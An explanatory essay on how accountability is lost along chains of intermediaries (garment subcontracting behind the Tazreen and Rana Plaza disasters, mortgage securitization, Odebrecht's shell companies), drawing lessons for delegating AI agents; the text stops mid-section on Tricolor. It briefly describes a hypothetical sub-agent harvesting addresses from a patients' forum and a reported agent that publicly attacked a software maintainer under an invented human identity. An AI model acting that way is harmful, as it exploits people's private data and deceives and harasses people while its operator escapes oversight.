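# Accountability loss in subcontracting, securitization and shell-company chains, and the lessons for AI agents

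## What accountability means in a chain of intermediaries

Companies, banks and individuals often get things done through others, who pass part of the work on again. Clothing brands buy from suppliers who subcontract the sewing, banks sell the loans they make, and people hold money through companies owned by other companies. Most of this is ordinary business. But when someone is harmed far down the chain, they may find nobody who has to answer for it, and those who benefited may not know what happened. The same problem now arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and can delegate parts of them to other agents.

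In the last week of October 2012, a Walmart supplier ordered shorts from Simco, a Bangladeshi garment maker. Simco passed the work to another company without Walmart's permission (Lahiri and al-Mahmood 2012, *Bangladesh*, Wall Street Journal). On 24 November, that company's factory, Tazreen Fashions, burned down and 112 workers died.

Antonio Ibanez borrowed money in 2005 to buy a property in Springfield, Massachusetts. His lender, Rose Mortgage, sold the loan to Option One. The loan then passed through two Lehman Brothers companies and a third firm to U.S. Bank, which held it in trust for investors, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. When U.S. Bank foreclosed in 2007, it could not produce a written assignment of the mortgage, and the state's highest court voided the foreclosure sale in 2011, according to the Harvard Law Review note *U.S. Bank National Ass'n v. Ibanez* (2012).

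The Brazilian construction group Odebrecht paid about $788 million in bribes in twelve countries. A bribe might go from one of its New York accounts to the account of a shell company (a company with no real business of its own) in the British Virgin Islands, and pass through up to four levels of offshore accounts before it reached an official. These details come from the US Department of Justice's criminal charge, *United States of America against Odebrecht S.A* (2016).

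Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to win new customers. The agent assigns one sub-agent to find addresses, another to write messages and a third to send them. The first sub-agent, told only to find as many addresses as possible, copies them from a patients' forum, and several hundred people get advertisements at addresses they had given in confidence. The shop owner never learns where the addresses came from.

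Each of these is a chain of parties in which each passes a task, an asset or money to the next. The chain runs for the benefit of the party at the top, such as the clothing brand, the bank that packages loans for investors, the real owner of a shell company or the user of an AI agent. An intermediary is any party between the top and the one that finally acts. In the loan chain, the money that pays for such lending moves down through the bank to the lender who dealt with Ibanez, while the loan documents move up from the lender toward the bank.

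### Accountability, and two ways to lose it

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which politicians and scholars apply the word to almost anything they admire in an institution. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. Openness alone is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation discloses. A chain of intermediaries is accountable when someone can identify a responsible party, make it explain its conduct, and make it pay or stop.

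Bovens also describes accountability in a chain of political delegation. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, so everyone in the middle answers to the link above and judges the link below. Supply chains can work the same way. Walmart's supplier answered to Walmart, which dropped it after the Tazreen fire. But that arrangement protects Walmart. The workers at Tazreen had delegated nothing to anyone, so they needed a different kind of forum that hears complaints from people who never hired anyone in the chain.

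Knowledge can be lost along a chain, so that nobody at the top knows what happened at the bottom. After the fire, the factory's owner, Delwar Hossain, insisted he did not know the workshop was making clothes for Walmart, while Walmart said the factory was not authorized to make them. Both statements appear in a Reuters investigation that Street Sense Media ran as *Apparel Factory Fire Reveals Big Brands' Shadowy Supply Chains*. U.S. Bank had lost track of the proof of its own title. One of the Massachusetts justices wrote of the banks' "utter carelessness" in documenting what they owned.

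A chain can also lose responsibility, meaning that someone knows what happened but nobody can make them answer for it. Better reporting to headquarters would not have helped at Odebrecht, because its executives already knew a great deal about the bribes. A special division tracked the payments in a shadow budget on its own computer system, and a senior executive approved them until about 2009.

The two losses reinforce each other. If ignorance excuses a company, the company benefits from staying ignorant. Several brands whose goods were found at Tazreen said the goods were there without their knowledge or approval. In *Bangladesh: After Fire, Companies Evade Compensation*, Human Rights Watch (2013) rejected this defence, arguing that under the UN's guiding principles every firm should check its supply chain and provide a remedy to people whose rights were violated there.

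### Four questions

Four questions serve to judge any such case, and any remedy that somebody proposes for it:

1. Can anyone identify the party that acted?
2. Did those above it know, or could they have found out?
3. Can a court or regulator reach them?
4. Can they pay, or can someone stop them?

Identifying the actor was easy at Tazreen, where the factory had burned, but it is much harder when the actor is a shell company. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, reports that prosecutors and police find it a significant challenge to identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. A similar problem has already arisen with an AI agent. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, publicly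 attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent, which went by an invented human identity, was the only actor anyone could identify, because the person who ran it stayed unknown.

The words "could have found out" are an important part of the second question. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives are not excused for failing to foresee a particular subordinate's act if mistakes of that kind were probable. In a letter to Walmart's chief executive, Human Rights Watch cited inspection reports from May and December 2011, found in the factory after the fire, that appeared to show breaches of many provisions of Walmart's own code. The reports bear on whether headquarters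 could have known, though they do not prove that anyone there had read them.

Chance often determines whether a court can reach a party. American prosecutors had a basis for pursuing a Brazilian company because they could list New York bank accounts and meetings in Miami among its acts. Massachusetts allows a mortgage holder to foreclose without asking a court first, so a judge saw the Ibanez paperwork only because the bank went to court in 2008 to confirm its title. Ibanez had not responded when the bank asked for a default judgment, but the judge still ruled against the bank.

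Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay the damages a court would award, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter such a party. A company with enough money may still not pay. Human Rights Watch reported that when al-Jazeera asked Walmart about compensation for the Tazreen victims, the company answered that it was putting its resources into preventing future tragedies. An AI agent is an extreme case because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, nobody can sue or imprison it. However, its operator may be able to switch it off, whereas a retailer cannot shut down a factory two links away in its supply chain.

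Some of these questions matter more than others. A legislature can make the party at the top of the chain pay for harm further down, regardless of what that party knew or which intermediary was at fault. The first two questions then matter much less, as long as someone can find that party. A liability rule alone can't resolve the other two. A party is unaccountable, however much is known about it, if no court can reach it, or if it has no money and nobody can stop it.

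### Why chains exist

A long chain can form without anyone trying to avoid responsibility. Retailers mostly specialize in selling and leave the sewing to factories, and a supplier that can subcontract can accept orders larger than its own workshop could fill. Pressure to cut costs also lengthens chains, sometimes harmfully. The Reuters reporters found that Bangladeshi suppliers routinely subcontracted because Western brands wanted huge volumes fast and at very low prices.

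In lending, intermediaries also spread risk. U.S. Bank held the Ibanez mortgage in a pool with more than a thousand others. An investor with a small claim on a thousand mortgages hardly notices when one borrower defaults, whereas a lender that kept one large loan might. Firms that deploy AI buy in models, data and tools because these would be prohibitively expensive to develop alone, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a study of AI supply chains. Even the companies and trusts that launderers favour have an essential role in legitimate commerce, according to FATF's *Transparency and beneficial ownership*.

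Honest and dishonest chains use the same parts. FATF and the Egmont Group observe that people who want to hide what they own often do it in plain sight, using the ordinary infrastructure of trade to look legitimate. Some chains are neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. Hopkins and colleagues count risk outsourcing and liability avoidance among the forces that shape who can get redress in an AI supply chain, and it can be difficult to tell from outside whether a firm is spreading a risk or shifting it onto somebody else.

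### The problem of many hands

Blame can be hard to assign even when nobody hides anything. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone together, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

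In applying the causal test, Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it had nobody else been ready to do the same. This addresses the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. Intermediaries can often say this truthfully; another workshop might have taken Simco's order, for example. But Thompson argues that if the excuse works for one participant, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible for an outcome that people plainly caused.

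Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that even after investigators have given everyone a fair share of the blame for an oil spill or a banking crisis, the shares add up to less than the harm. He proposes appointing particular people to monitor an organisation's structure and correct it, so that after the next failure everyone knows who had that duty. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many people involved. His aim is to align responsibility, which means having contributed to an outcome, with accountability, which means having to answer for it.

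Braham and van Hees (2009) dispute that the difficulty is so fundamental. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they argue that claims of impossibility "in principle" are made too quickly and result mainly from faulty method. Thompson's later work is closer to their view than his phrase suggests, since he too thinks that investigators give up far too early on finding individuals responsible.

Thompson and Bovens both had organisations in mind. For Bovens, the simplest way around the problem of many hands is to hold the organisation itself liable and let it work out which employee did what. A chain of separate companies lacks that option. Simco, Walmart's supplier and Walmart were three separate companies, so a court had no single organisation to hold liable for all of them, and each could blame the next.

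Deliberate concealment is different from the problem of many hands, although the two can look the same to a victim. Publishing every relevant document would have settled most of the Odebrecht case, because the US Department of Justice found that the highest levels of the company had directed the scheme, and the company pleaded guilty. It would not have settled who was responsible for the financial crisis that began in 2007. Congress set up a commission to investigate the crisis, and the majority's report blamed so many people and institutions that dissenting members complained, "When everything is important, nothing is." Disclosure is the natural remedy for concealment, while the problem of many hands requires deciding beforehand who will answer for any harm.

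Some chains fall between the two. Nguyen and colleagues draw on earlier researchers, who argue that organisations exploit a lack of accountability they have no wish to fix. They go further, claiming that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They base this claim on 15 papers, 27 interviews with AI professionals and an application to OpenClaw. These are good evidence of how practitioners see the problem, but much weaker evidence that no liability rule could solve it. They acknowledge that changing the arrangement may make accountability possible again.

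### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Court files and disaster investigations can trace an order or a payment document by document and show at which link somebody lost track of it. They mostly cover chains that failed badly, so they don't show how often chains fail. Economic and legal theory, which reasons from assumptions about incentives, can explain why an instruction or a standard should weaken from link to link, an effect economists call control loss. The size of that effect in a real industry has to be measured.

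Laboratory experimenters can isolate the effect of delegation on behaviour by randomly assigning people to act directly or through a go-between, but the stakes are small and the tasks artificial. Statisticians can use records of thousands of loans or orders to find out how common a pattern was and what a careful buyer could have seen at the time. Establishing cause from such records is harder, since two things that move together may both depend on a third.

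Field tests examine how real gatekeepers behave. Gatekeepers are outside parties, such as auditors or company-formation agents, who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing their services. A researcher who poses as a suspicious customer learns how the gatekeeper responds, but not whether refusals would reduce crime or just send the customer elsewhere. Legislators want to know whether behaviour changes when the law makes the top of the chain liable, and before-and-after comparisons come closest to showing this. However, other things change in the same years, and a comparison group helps only if both groups would have followed the same course without the change in law.

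## Case reports from garment factories

Three disasters within eight months showed how clothing orders move through South Asia. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. A fire at the Tazreen factory near Dhaka followed in November, and in April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, also near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,130. Lawsuits, criminal trials and campaigners' investigations have since documented much of what buyers ordered and what inspectors checked.

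### How an order travels

A clothing brand designs a garment and sets a price and a delivery date. A buying agent, who earns a commission, finds a factory willing to accept both. The brand authorizes that factory and may send inspectors to it. If the factory has more orders than it can finish in time, it may pass some to a smaller workshop that the brand has never listed. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) estimates that Bangladesh has up to 3,000 subcontractors, which help the larger "mother" factories cope as export orders rise and fall.

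Each party in the chain mostly knows only the ones next to it. The brand knows its agent and the authorized factory. The factory's manager knows where the work went but has a reason to keep quiet, because the brand might cancel the order. The workshop's owner knows who delivered the fabric and may see the brand's name on the labels, but has no contract with the brand. According to Barrett and colleagues, Western buyers often don't know that their orders have been subcontracted.

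Factories keep subcontracting for financial reasons. Suppose a factory has promised 100,000 pairs of shorts and has $1 a pair to spend on sewing. If a workshop sews 30,000 of them for 70 cents each, the factory earns $9,000 on shorts it didn't sew, and it delivers on time. The workshop has to cover wages, rent and safety measures such as fire doors out of its 70 cents. These figures are invented, but Barrett and colleagues found that real subcontractors have very slim margins. They also argue that brands came to Bangladesh for its low prices and then pushed them lower, which left factory owners little to invest in safety.

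### Ali Enterprises

The chain in Karachi was short, and nobody had hidden the factory. KiK, a German discount clothing retailer, had bought most of the factory's output for several years, according to BHR Law's *Kik Case*, a summary of the later lawsuit. KiK also had a code of conduct that it could have enforced against the factory.

Auditors certified Ali Enterprises shortly before the fire. Claeson (2015), in *Emerging from the Tragedies in Bangladesh*, attributes this to a rush to certify, which began when Pakistan's labour ministry used industry certificates to reduce its own inspection work. The same certificate therefore reassured foreign buyers and replaced a state inspection. Eva-Maria Kieninger notes in *Einführung zu den 24. Würzburg Europarechtstagen zum Thema Corporate Social Responsibility* that the factory's fire protection was inadequate, whatever started the fire. A buyer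 who relied on the certificate would have believed that the protection was adequate.

### Tazreen

Walmart's defence was that it had never authorized the factory to which Simco passed the order, but that doesn't mean the factory was unknown. Inspection reports from 2011, cited by Human Rights Watch, had recorded problems there months before the shorts arrived. A brand that refuses to authorize a factory after a bad report keeps the factory off its approved list, but this doesn't help the workers if orders still arrive through a supplier.

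### Rana Plaza

Five factories in Rana Plaza made clothes for Benetton, Bonmarché, Joe Fresh, Mango, Primark, Walmart and others. The municipality had approved the building in 2006 as a six-storey shopping complex. In 2008 it received an application for four more floors. According to an anti-corruption investigation described in the Dhaka Tribune's *Rana Plaza corruption case* (2026), officials opened new files that concealed information from the earlier approval, and approved a ten-storey design. The municipality later let the garment factories move in.

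Inspectors visited the factories, but not to check the building's structure. The Business Social Compliance Initiative, an industry auditing scheme, had audited two of the five factories, and a third advertised on its website that it had passed. Loblaw, the Canadian retailer that sells Joe Fresh, hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas in 2011 and again in 2012. Both times it chose a "basic social audit", which covered some workplace safety but not the building's structure or its compliance with building codes, according to BHR Law's *Das v George Weston*. Loblaw's chairman later acknowledged that workers had faced unacceptable risk.

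On 23 April 2013 workers noticed deep cracks in the walls and pillars. A local engineer declared the building unsafe, and police ordered everyone out. The owner, Sohel Rana, insisted nothing was wrong, and the factory managers told workers to return the next morning or risk losing their jobs. Just before nine on the 24th, the power failed, heavy diesel generators started on the upper floors, and the building collapsed.

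In the sequence that Barrett and colleagues reconstruct, hundreds of people at the bottom of the chain knew about the danger a day ahead, whereas the usual picture is of a chain in which nobody knows. None of these people had the power to halt production, and the inspection reports that buyers had paid for could not have revealed the danger.

### Lawsuits against the buyers

Four Pakistanis sued KiK in Dortmund, seeking €30,000 each for pain and suffering. Three had lost sons in the Karachi fire and the fourth had survived it. They argued that KiK owed the workers a duty of care because it could put economic pressure on the factory and enforce the code of conduct there. In August 2016 the court accepted jurisdiction and granted them legal aid, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lawsuit against KiK & question of supply chain liability* (2016).

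*Jabir v KiK* failed because the victims sued too late. EU rules required the German judges to apply Pakistani law, which gave the victims one year from the fire, or two at most, to sue, as the appeal court explains in Oberlandesgericht Hamm's *Schmerzensgeldanspruch gegen Textildiscounter*. They sued in 2015. The Dortmund court dismissed the case in January 2019 without deciding whether a retailer owes a duty to its supplier's workers under Pakistani law, according to its press release, Landgericht Dortmund's *Landgericht Dortmuind weist Klage gegen KIK wegen Verjährung ab* (2019). The claimants sought legal aid for an appeal, arguing that the court had misjudged the deadline.

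The case had other aims besides winning damages. *Strategic Litigation against the Misconduct of Multinational Enterprises*, which Bader, Saage-Maaß and Terwindt wrote from the claimants' side, describes it as part of a campaign to hold everyone who contributed to the fire legally responsible and to let workers from the far end of the supply chain testify in Germany.

Canadian judges did rule on duty of care. In *Das v George Weston*, victims of the Rana Plaza collapse brought a $2 billion claim against Loblaw, its parent company George Weston and Bureau Veritas. An Ontario court dismissed it in 2017, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018. *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim* (Pitel, 2018) reports that the Court of Appeal applied the law of Bangladesh and held that most of the claims were too late. According to the Business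 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Loblaws & Bureau Veritas class action lawsuit (re Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh)*, the deadline did not bar workers who had been minors when the building fell, but their claims failed because neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas owed them a duty of care.

Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* lists the appeal judges' reasons. Loblaw had little control over the factories, was in a different business, knew no more than they did about structural safety and had never undertaken to check the structure. Bureau Veritas escaped liability on similar grounds, since nobody had hired it to inspect for structural integrity. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal.

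The judges accepted that a buyer or an auditor might owe a duty to third parties, but only as far as it had promised to check. On that reasoning, a company that buys a narrow inspection takes on less legal risk than one that buys a thorough one, and the gap in Loblaw's audits helped to defeat the claim. But if every inspection made the buyer liable for whatever the inspector missed, some buyers would stop inspecting or stop buying from poor countries. Mondaq's *Who is my neighbour* says the 2017 court shared this worry and didn't want to deter responsible foreign investment. A legislature could avoid both problems by making the buyer liable whether or not it inspects.

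### The criminal trials in Bangladesh

Fourteen years after the Tazreen factory fire, the trial has not reached a verdict. Police charged 13 people in December 2013, including the owner, Delwar Hossain, and his wife. Khan (2026), in *14 years on, Tazreen factory fire trial yet to finish recording testimony*, reports that the court had heard 19 of 104 witnesses by 24 November 2026. At that pace, hearing the other 85 would take about half a century. The state's lawyer told Khan that witnesses ignore summonses and even arrest warrants. The prosecution produced no witnesses at the hearings in July and October, and the next hearing is on 7 January 2027.

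The Rana Plaza murder case has recently moved somewhat faster. The court framed charges against 41 people in 2016, but eight of them went to the High Court, which halted the proceedings, and the first witness did not testify until January 2022, according to The Asian Age (2026). By May 2026 the court had heard 150 of 594 witnesses. Police could not find their lead investigator in the case, who had ignored summonses for 18 months, according to *Key investigator's prolonged absence delays Rana Plaza murder case trial* (2026), a report from Bangladesh's national news agency, BSS. Rana was in jail, 25 of the accused were on bail, 13 had absconded and two had died.

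Prosecutors filed six cases over the collapse, and only one, about concealed assets, had ended by April 2026, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Rana Plaza collapse*. The trial over building code breaches had not begun. BSS's *Court to hear arguments afresh in Rana Plaza corruption case* (2026) reports that the judge in the remaining corruption case was due to give his verdict on 1 September but instead ordered fresh arguments for 6 October.

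### Applying the four questions

Although anyone could identify the factories, it took physical evidence to identify their buyers. Claeson writes that after each of the three disasters, no company came forward to say it had used the factory and would compensate the victims. Union organizers and their supporters searched the ashes and rubble for clothing labels and photographed them, and companies began to offer money after the international media showed the pictures. If the labels had burned, some victims might never have known which companies to ask for compensation.

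The buyers could have found out more than they did, though this would have been harder for Walmart. KiK had dealt with one factory for years and could have sent someone to test the fire exits. Loblaw could have paid for a structural inspection. Walmart would have had to trace an order that its supplier and Simco had moved without telling it, but anyone who read the 2011 reports should have realized that Tazreen was a dangerous place for Walmart's goods to end up.

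A German court had jurisdiction over KiK, but the victims lost because the law of the country where the factory stood governed their claim, and its deadline for suing passed while they were still working out whom to sue and where. Criminal courts in Bangladesh have jurisdiction over the people nearest the harm, but they have struggled to bring in witnesses and, in the Rana Plaza case, even some of the accused.

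The brands had the money to compensate victims, but could largely choose whether to pay. Some refused, saying they had not known where their suppliers had sent the work. Others preferred to donate through relief organisations. Claeson, a long-standing critic of corporate auditing, objects that such charity treats the harm as nobody's fault and need not replace the income a family has lost. The Rana Plaza Arrangement came closer to compensation. Under it, a committee drawn from several groups set payments for about 3,600 victims or their families, following the International Labour Organization's convention on employment injuries.

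Buyers could also have stopped the work by withdrawing their orders. After Rana Plaza, brands and unions based the Bangladesh Accord, a binding safety agreement, on that power.

### What disasters leave out

All three sites had passed audits or held certificates, and so had the sites of earlier disasters. In 2010 a fire killed 21 workers at Garib & Garib, a sweater factory that H&M had inspected four months earlier. Because these cases were chosen for ending in disaster, they cannot establish that audits are worthless.

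Suppose that 90 percent of exporting factories have had an audit and that an audit halves the risk of a disaster. Audited factories would still have 45 out of every 55 disasters, because there are so many of them. The chance that three separate disasters would all happen at audited factories would be about 55 percent, compared with 73 percent if audits did nothing. Three cases therefore provide little evidence of whether audits reduce risk, although one is enough to show that a certificate does not guarantee safety.

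Unauthorized subcontracting raises the same difficulty. The Tazreen files prove that an order can reach a factory the brand has not approved, and they document the route. But when an unapproved factory completes an order without a fire, no court or journalist records the case. Even the total number of factories is unknown, with estimates for Bangladesh's export industry running from about 4,000 to more than 8,000. To find out how often orders are subcontracted without authorization, researchers need records of ordinary orders, and they have since obtained data on some 32,000.

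## Case reports from the mortgage market before and after 2008

Companies that bought mortgages before 2008 often saw less of the borrower's paperwork than the seller had. Banks bought home loans, pooled them and sold investors claims on the payments, a process called securitization. It spread quickly in subprime lending, or lending to people with weak credit. Subprime loans grew from 6 percent of new American mortgage lending in 2001 to 20 percent in 2006, according to *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, 2013). Over the same years, the share of subprime and similar loans that went into securities rose from under half to over 80 percent.

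### The path of one loan

Suppose a couple borrows $200,000 in early 2006 to buy a house (the amounts here are invented). A mortgage broker meets them, fills in the application and sends it to a lender. The broker earns $4,000 on the day the loan closes, and perhaps more if the couple accepts a higher interest rate than they qualified for. The broker may know that one of them has just lost a job. If the lender offers a low-documentation loan, which requires little proof of income, it receives only an income figure on a form.

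The lender checks the couple's credit score, orders an appraisal of the house and pays out the $200,000 from a short-term credit line. Two months later it sells the loan to an investment bank for $204,000, repays the credit line and lends again. The bank receives a file of documents and a spreadsheet row with the credit score, the stated income and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. It checks the spreadsheet row for every loan but opens only some of the files.

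The bank moves a few thousand loans into a trust that exists only to own them. The trust sells bonds to investors and pays the bank with the proceeds, so the bank has its profit within months. The bank also pays the rating agencies, which grade the bonds from the spreadsheet. Investors read a prospectus that gives averages for the whole pool, so they don't learn about the couple's lost job.

From then on, the couple pays a servicer, a company that collects the payments for a yearly fee of about half a percent of the balance, or $1,000 here. A trustee, usually a bank, passes the money to the investors, who may wait up to 30 years to receive all of it. The investors know less about the couple than anyone else in the chain does, though they depend most on the couple's payments.

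If the couple falls behind, lower payments might cost the investors less than a foreclosure. But the servicer negotiates with the couple, while the loss falls on scattered investors who would have to coordinate to change the servicer's instructions. Keys and colleagues consider this split a major reason why borrowers rarely renegotiated their loans, although they add that servicers also struggled to tell who would default without help.

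Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support home lending, securitized mortgages differently. They set strict guidelines for the lenders they bought from and guaranteed investors against default. Investors in the private trusts had no such guarantee.

### A second layer of securities

A trust's bonds come in slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first and the top slice last, so the top slice can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if the loans are risky. The middle slices were harder to sell, so banks pooled middle slices from many trusts and cut that pool into new slices, creating a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Rating agencies typically rated about 80 percent of a CDO AAA.

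That rating depended on the trusts not failing together. Suppose each trust has a middle slice that absorbs losses between 5 and 8 percent of its loans, and a CDO owns that slice from 100 trusts. If ten trusts lose 8 percent and the rest lose less than 5, the CDO loses a tenth of its value and its AAA investors lose nothing. If house prices fall everywhere and all 100 trusts lose 8 percent, the CDO is worthless, including its AAA part, while investors in the trusts' own top slices still lose nothing.

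An investor in the CDO who wanted to check the couple's income would have had to trace the CDO's holdings to 100 trusts, and the trusts' holdings to several hundred thousand loans. The bank and the CDO's manager began collecting fees long before anyone knew how those loans would perform.

### The duty to buy back bad loans

Investors accepted such thin information partly because the seller of each loan gave warranties, for example that the loan met the lender's guidelines and that the application contained no fraud. If a warranty proved false in a way that hurt the investors, the seller had to fix the problem or buy the loan back, usually at its full outstanding balance. Many contracts between lenders and banks also required the lender to buy back a loan if the borrower missed one of the first few payments. In principle, these terms made lenders bear the losses from their own careless lending.

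But the lender needed money to honour the promise, and many lenders had little. A lender with $50 million of its own capital might sell $10 billion of loans a year. If buyers return 2 percent of the loans, it must find $200 million to buy them back. If it can resell them for only 70 cents on the dollar, it loses $60 million and is insolvent. The safeguard therefore works only while bad loans are rare.

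New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, failed in much this way. In February 2007 it announced that it had set aside too little money for buy-backs and would have to correct its 2006 accounts. The banks that financed its lending cut off its credit, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 April. Anyone who still held a warranty from New Century now had a claim in the bankruptcy, alongside its other creditors.

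Some investors could seek payment from a richer company. Bank of America had bought Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, and in 2011 it agreed to pay $8.5 billion to settle buy-back claims from 530 trusts. That was 2% of the $424 billion of loans the trusts had started with.

The warranties were hard to enforce even against a solvent seller. Investors could not see the loan files, and trustees commonly had no duty to sue until holders of a quarter of the bonds told them to. Claims also expired, as they had for the families who sued KiK. In 2015 New York's highest court ruled in *ACE Securities v. DB Structured Products* that the six-year limit for suing began when the seller gave the warranties, not when it refused to buy a loan back. The time investors spent discovering bad loans therefore counted toward the limit.

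### What Clayton told the banks

Besides relying on warranties, the banks could inspect loans before buying them. Many hired Clayton Holdings to do this. Its senior vice president testified that Clayton pioneered the business in 1990 (Beal, 2010, *Testimony of Vicki Beal*). Its former president, Keith Johnson, told Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that Clayton was the largest such firm in the United States and Europe.

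Clayton's reviewers checked the files of more than 910,000 loans against the underwriting guidelines, according to figures published by HuffPost. Of these loans, 54 percent met the guidelines and another 18 percent fell short but had mitigating factors, such as a large down payment. Clayton flagged the remaining 28 percent, and its clients bought 39 percent of those anyway, or roughly 100,000 loans. Johnson testified that almost half the loans failed important benchmarks, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported. This matches the other figures if he counted the 18 percent with mitigating factors.

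The loans nobody examined probably did more damage. Clayton typically sampled about 10 percent of a pool, and sometimes only 5 percent. In a pool of 1,000 loans, for example, it might sample 100 and flag 28, of which the bank accepts 11 and rejects 17. If the other 900 loans are of the same quality, the bank also buys 252 that Clayton would have flagged. The review then reduces the share of substandard loans from 28 percent to about 27 percent. The unsampled loans would be better than this if the bank had picked suspicious ones for the sample. A bank that wanted a clean pool would have responded to such a sample by checking the rest or refusing to buy.

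HuffPost reported that traders whose bonuses depended largely on volume effectively ran securitization at many firms, and that risk managers could have used Clayton's findings to restrain them. This gave banks a reason not to use the findings.

Investors learned little of this. Prospectuses commonly warned that some loans were exceptions to the guidelines, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reviewed many of them and found that they did not disclose the sampling results. Johnson said Clayton had also told the credit rating agencies about the problem. Clayton objected that industry analysts had misinterpreted its reports, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010). The 39 percent doesn't measure fraud, since a bank could have good reasons to accept a flagged loan, but it shows that the banks had specific warnings about the loans they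 were selling, which is more than anyone has proved about Walmart and Tazreen.

### Lost records

American counties keep public registers of who holds a mortgage, and each transfer traditionally required a new filing and a fee. Lenders made an average of 7.6 million home loans a year in the 1990s, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), and activity rose rapidly after 2000. The industry had created a private registry, Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS), in the 1990s to save on filings. Homeowners who checked the county register found MERS listed as the mortgage holder, although it had never lent anyone money. With MERS listed, a loan could pass between member companies without another filing. Members were supposed to enter each sale in the MERS database but faced little penalty if they forgot.

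The gaps mattered when millions of borrowers stopped paying. In many states a servicer had to give a court a sworn statement from someone who had checked the borrower's records. Servicers had employees sign these statements in bulk, a practice known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of the lender GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute during working hours. After such testimony became public in 2010, several large banks suspended foreclosures.

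Ibanez's lender had signed an assignment of his mortgage without naming a recipient, and U.S. Bank did not obtain one naming itself until 14 months after the foreclosure sale. The bank argued that the securitization papers proved it had owned the mortgage all along. The Massachusetts court accepted that a trust agreement with a list of its loans might prove this, but the bank had submitted only an offering memorandum, which described an intended transfer. The bank had broken an old rule, so the judges also refused to limit the ruling to future foreclosures.

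Ibanez still owed the money, and a bank in this position could correct its paperwork and foreclose again. Innocent buyers could fare worse. Later in 2011 the same court held in *Bevilacqua v. Rodriguez* that a man who had bought a house after a similarly faulty foreclosure did not have good title to it.

These cases don't establish that banks commonly foreclosed on people who were paying. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from the largest servicers and found serious failures in how the servicers prepared documents. But they also found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that the servicers generally had enough paperwork to prove their right to foreclose.

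### Who paid

In 2012 five large servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over foreclosure abuses. About $1.5 billion of it went to people who had lost their homes, roughly $1,480 each. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America then settled claims over mortgage securities in 2013 and 2014 for a total of nearly $37 billion, more than a third of it in help for homeowners. JPMorgan acknowledged that employees had knowingly let loans that broke the guidelines into its securities. The companies' shareholders, including people who had bought their shares after the crisis, bore most of the cost.

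Few individuals were held accountable. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had to refer possible crimes to prosecutors and did so, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. The same article quotes Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, warning colleagues in 2004 of "a clear deterioration in the credit quality of loans being originated". Mozilo settled a civil case for $67.5 million in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing, and prosecutors never charged him. Kareem Serageldin, a Credit Suisse executive, went to prison for hiding losses on mortgage bonds, not for selling bad loans.

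A 2016 appeal ruling illustrates one obstacle to accountability. A jury had found Countrywide and one of its managers liable for fraud for selling Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans of lower quality than their contracts promised. The appeal judges overturned the verdict because breaking a contractual promise is fraud only if whoever made it never meant to keep it. The promises about loan quality had made the dispute a matter of contract, which the company could settle with money, rather than honesty.

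Prosecutors had more success in cases of plain deception. Lorraine Brown, whose company DocX produced more than a million forged or falsely notarized mortgage documents, got five years in prison. Lee Farkas, chairman of the lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, got 30 years for a $2.9 billion fraud that included selling loans to a bank after he had already sold them to others.

### Tricolor and First Brands

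Prosecutors say two American companies that failed in September 2025 used a version of Farkas's method. Tricolor, a Texas used-car dealer, lent to buyers with weak credit, borrowed from banks against some of those car loans, and packaged others into bonds. The car loans were collateral, meaning lenders could claim them if Tricolor didn't repay. By August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion, according to *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

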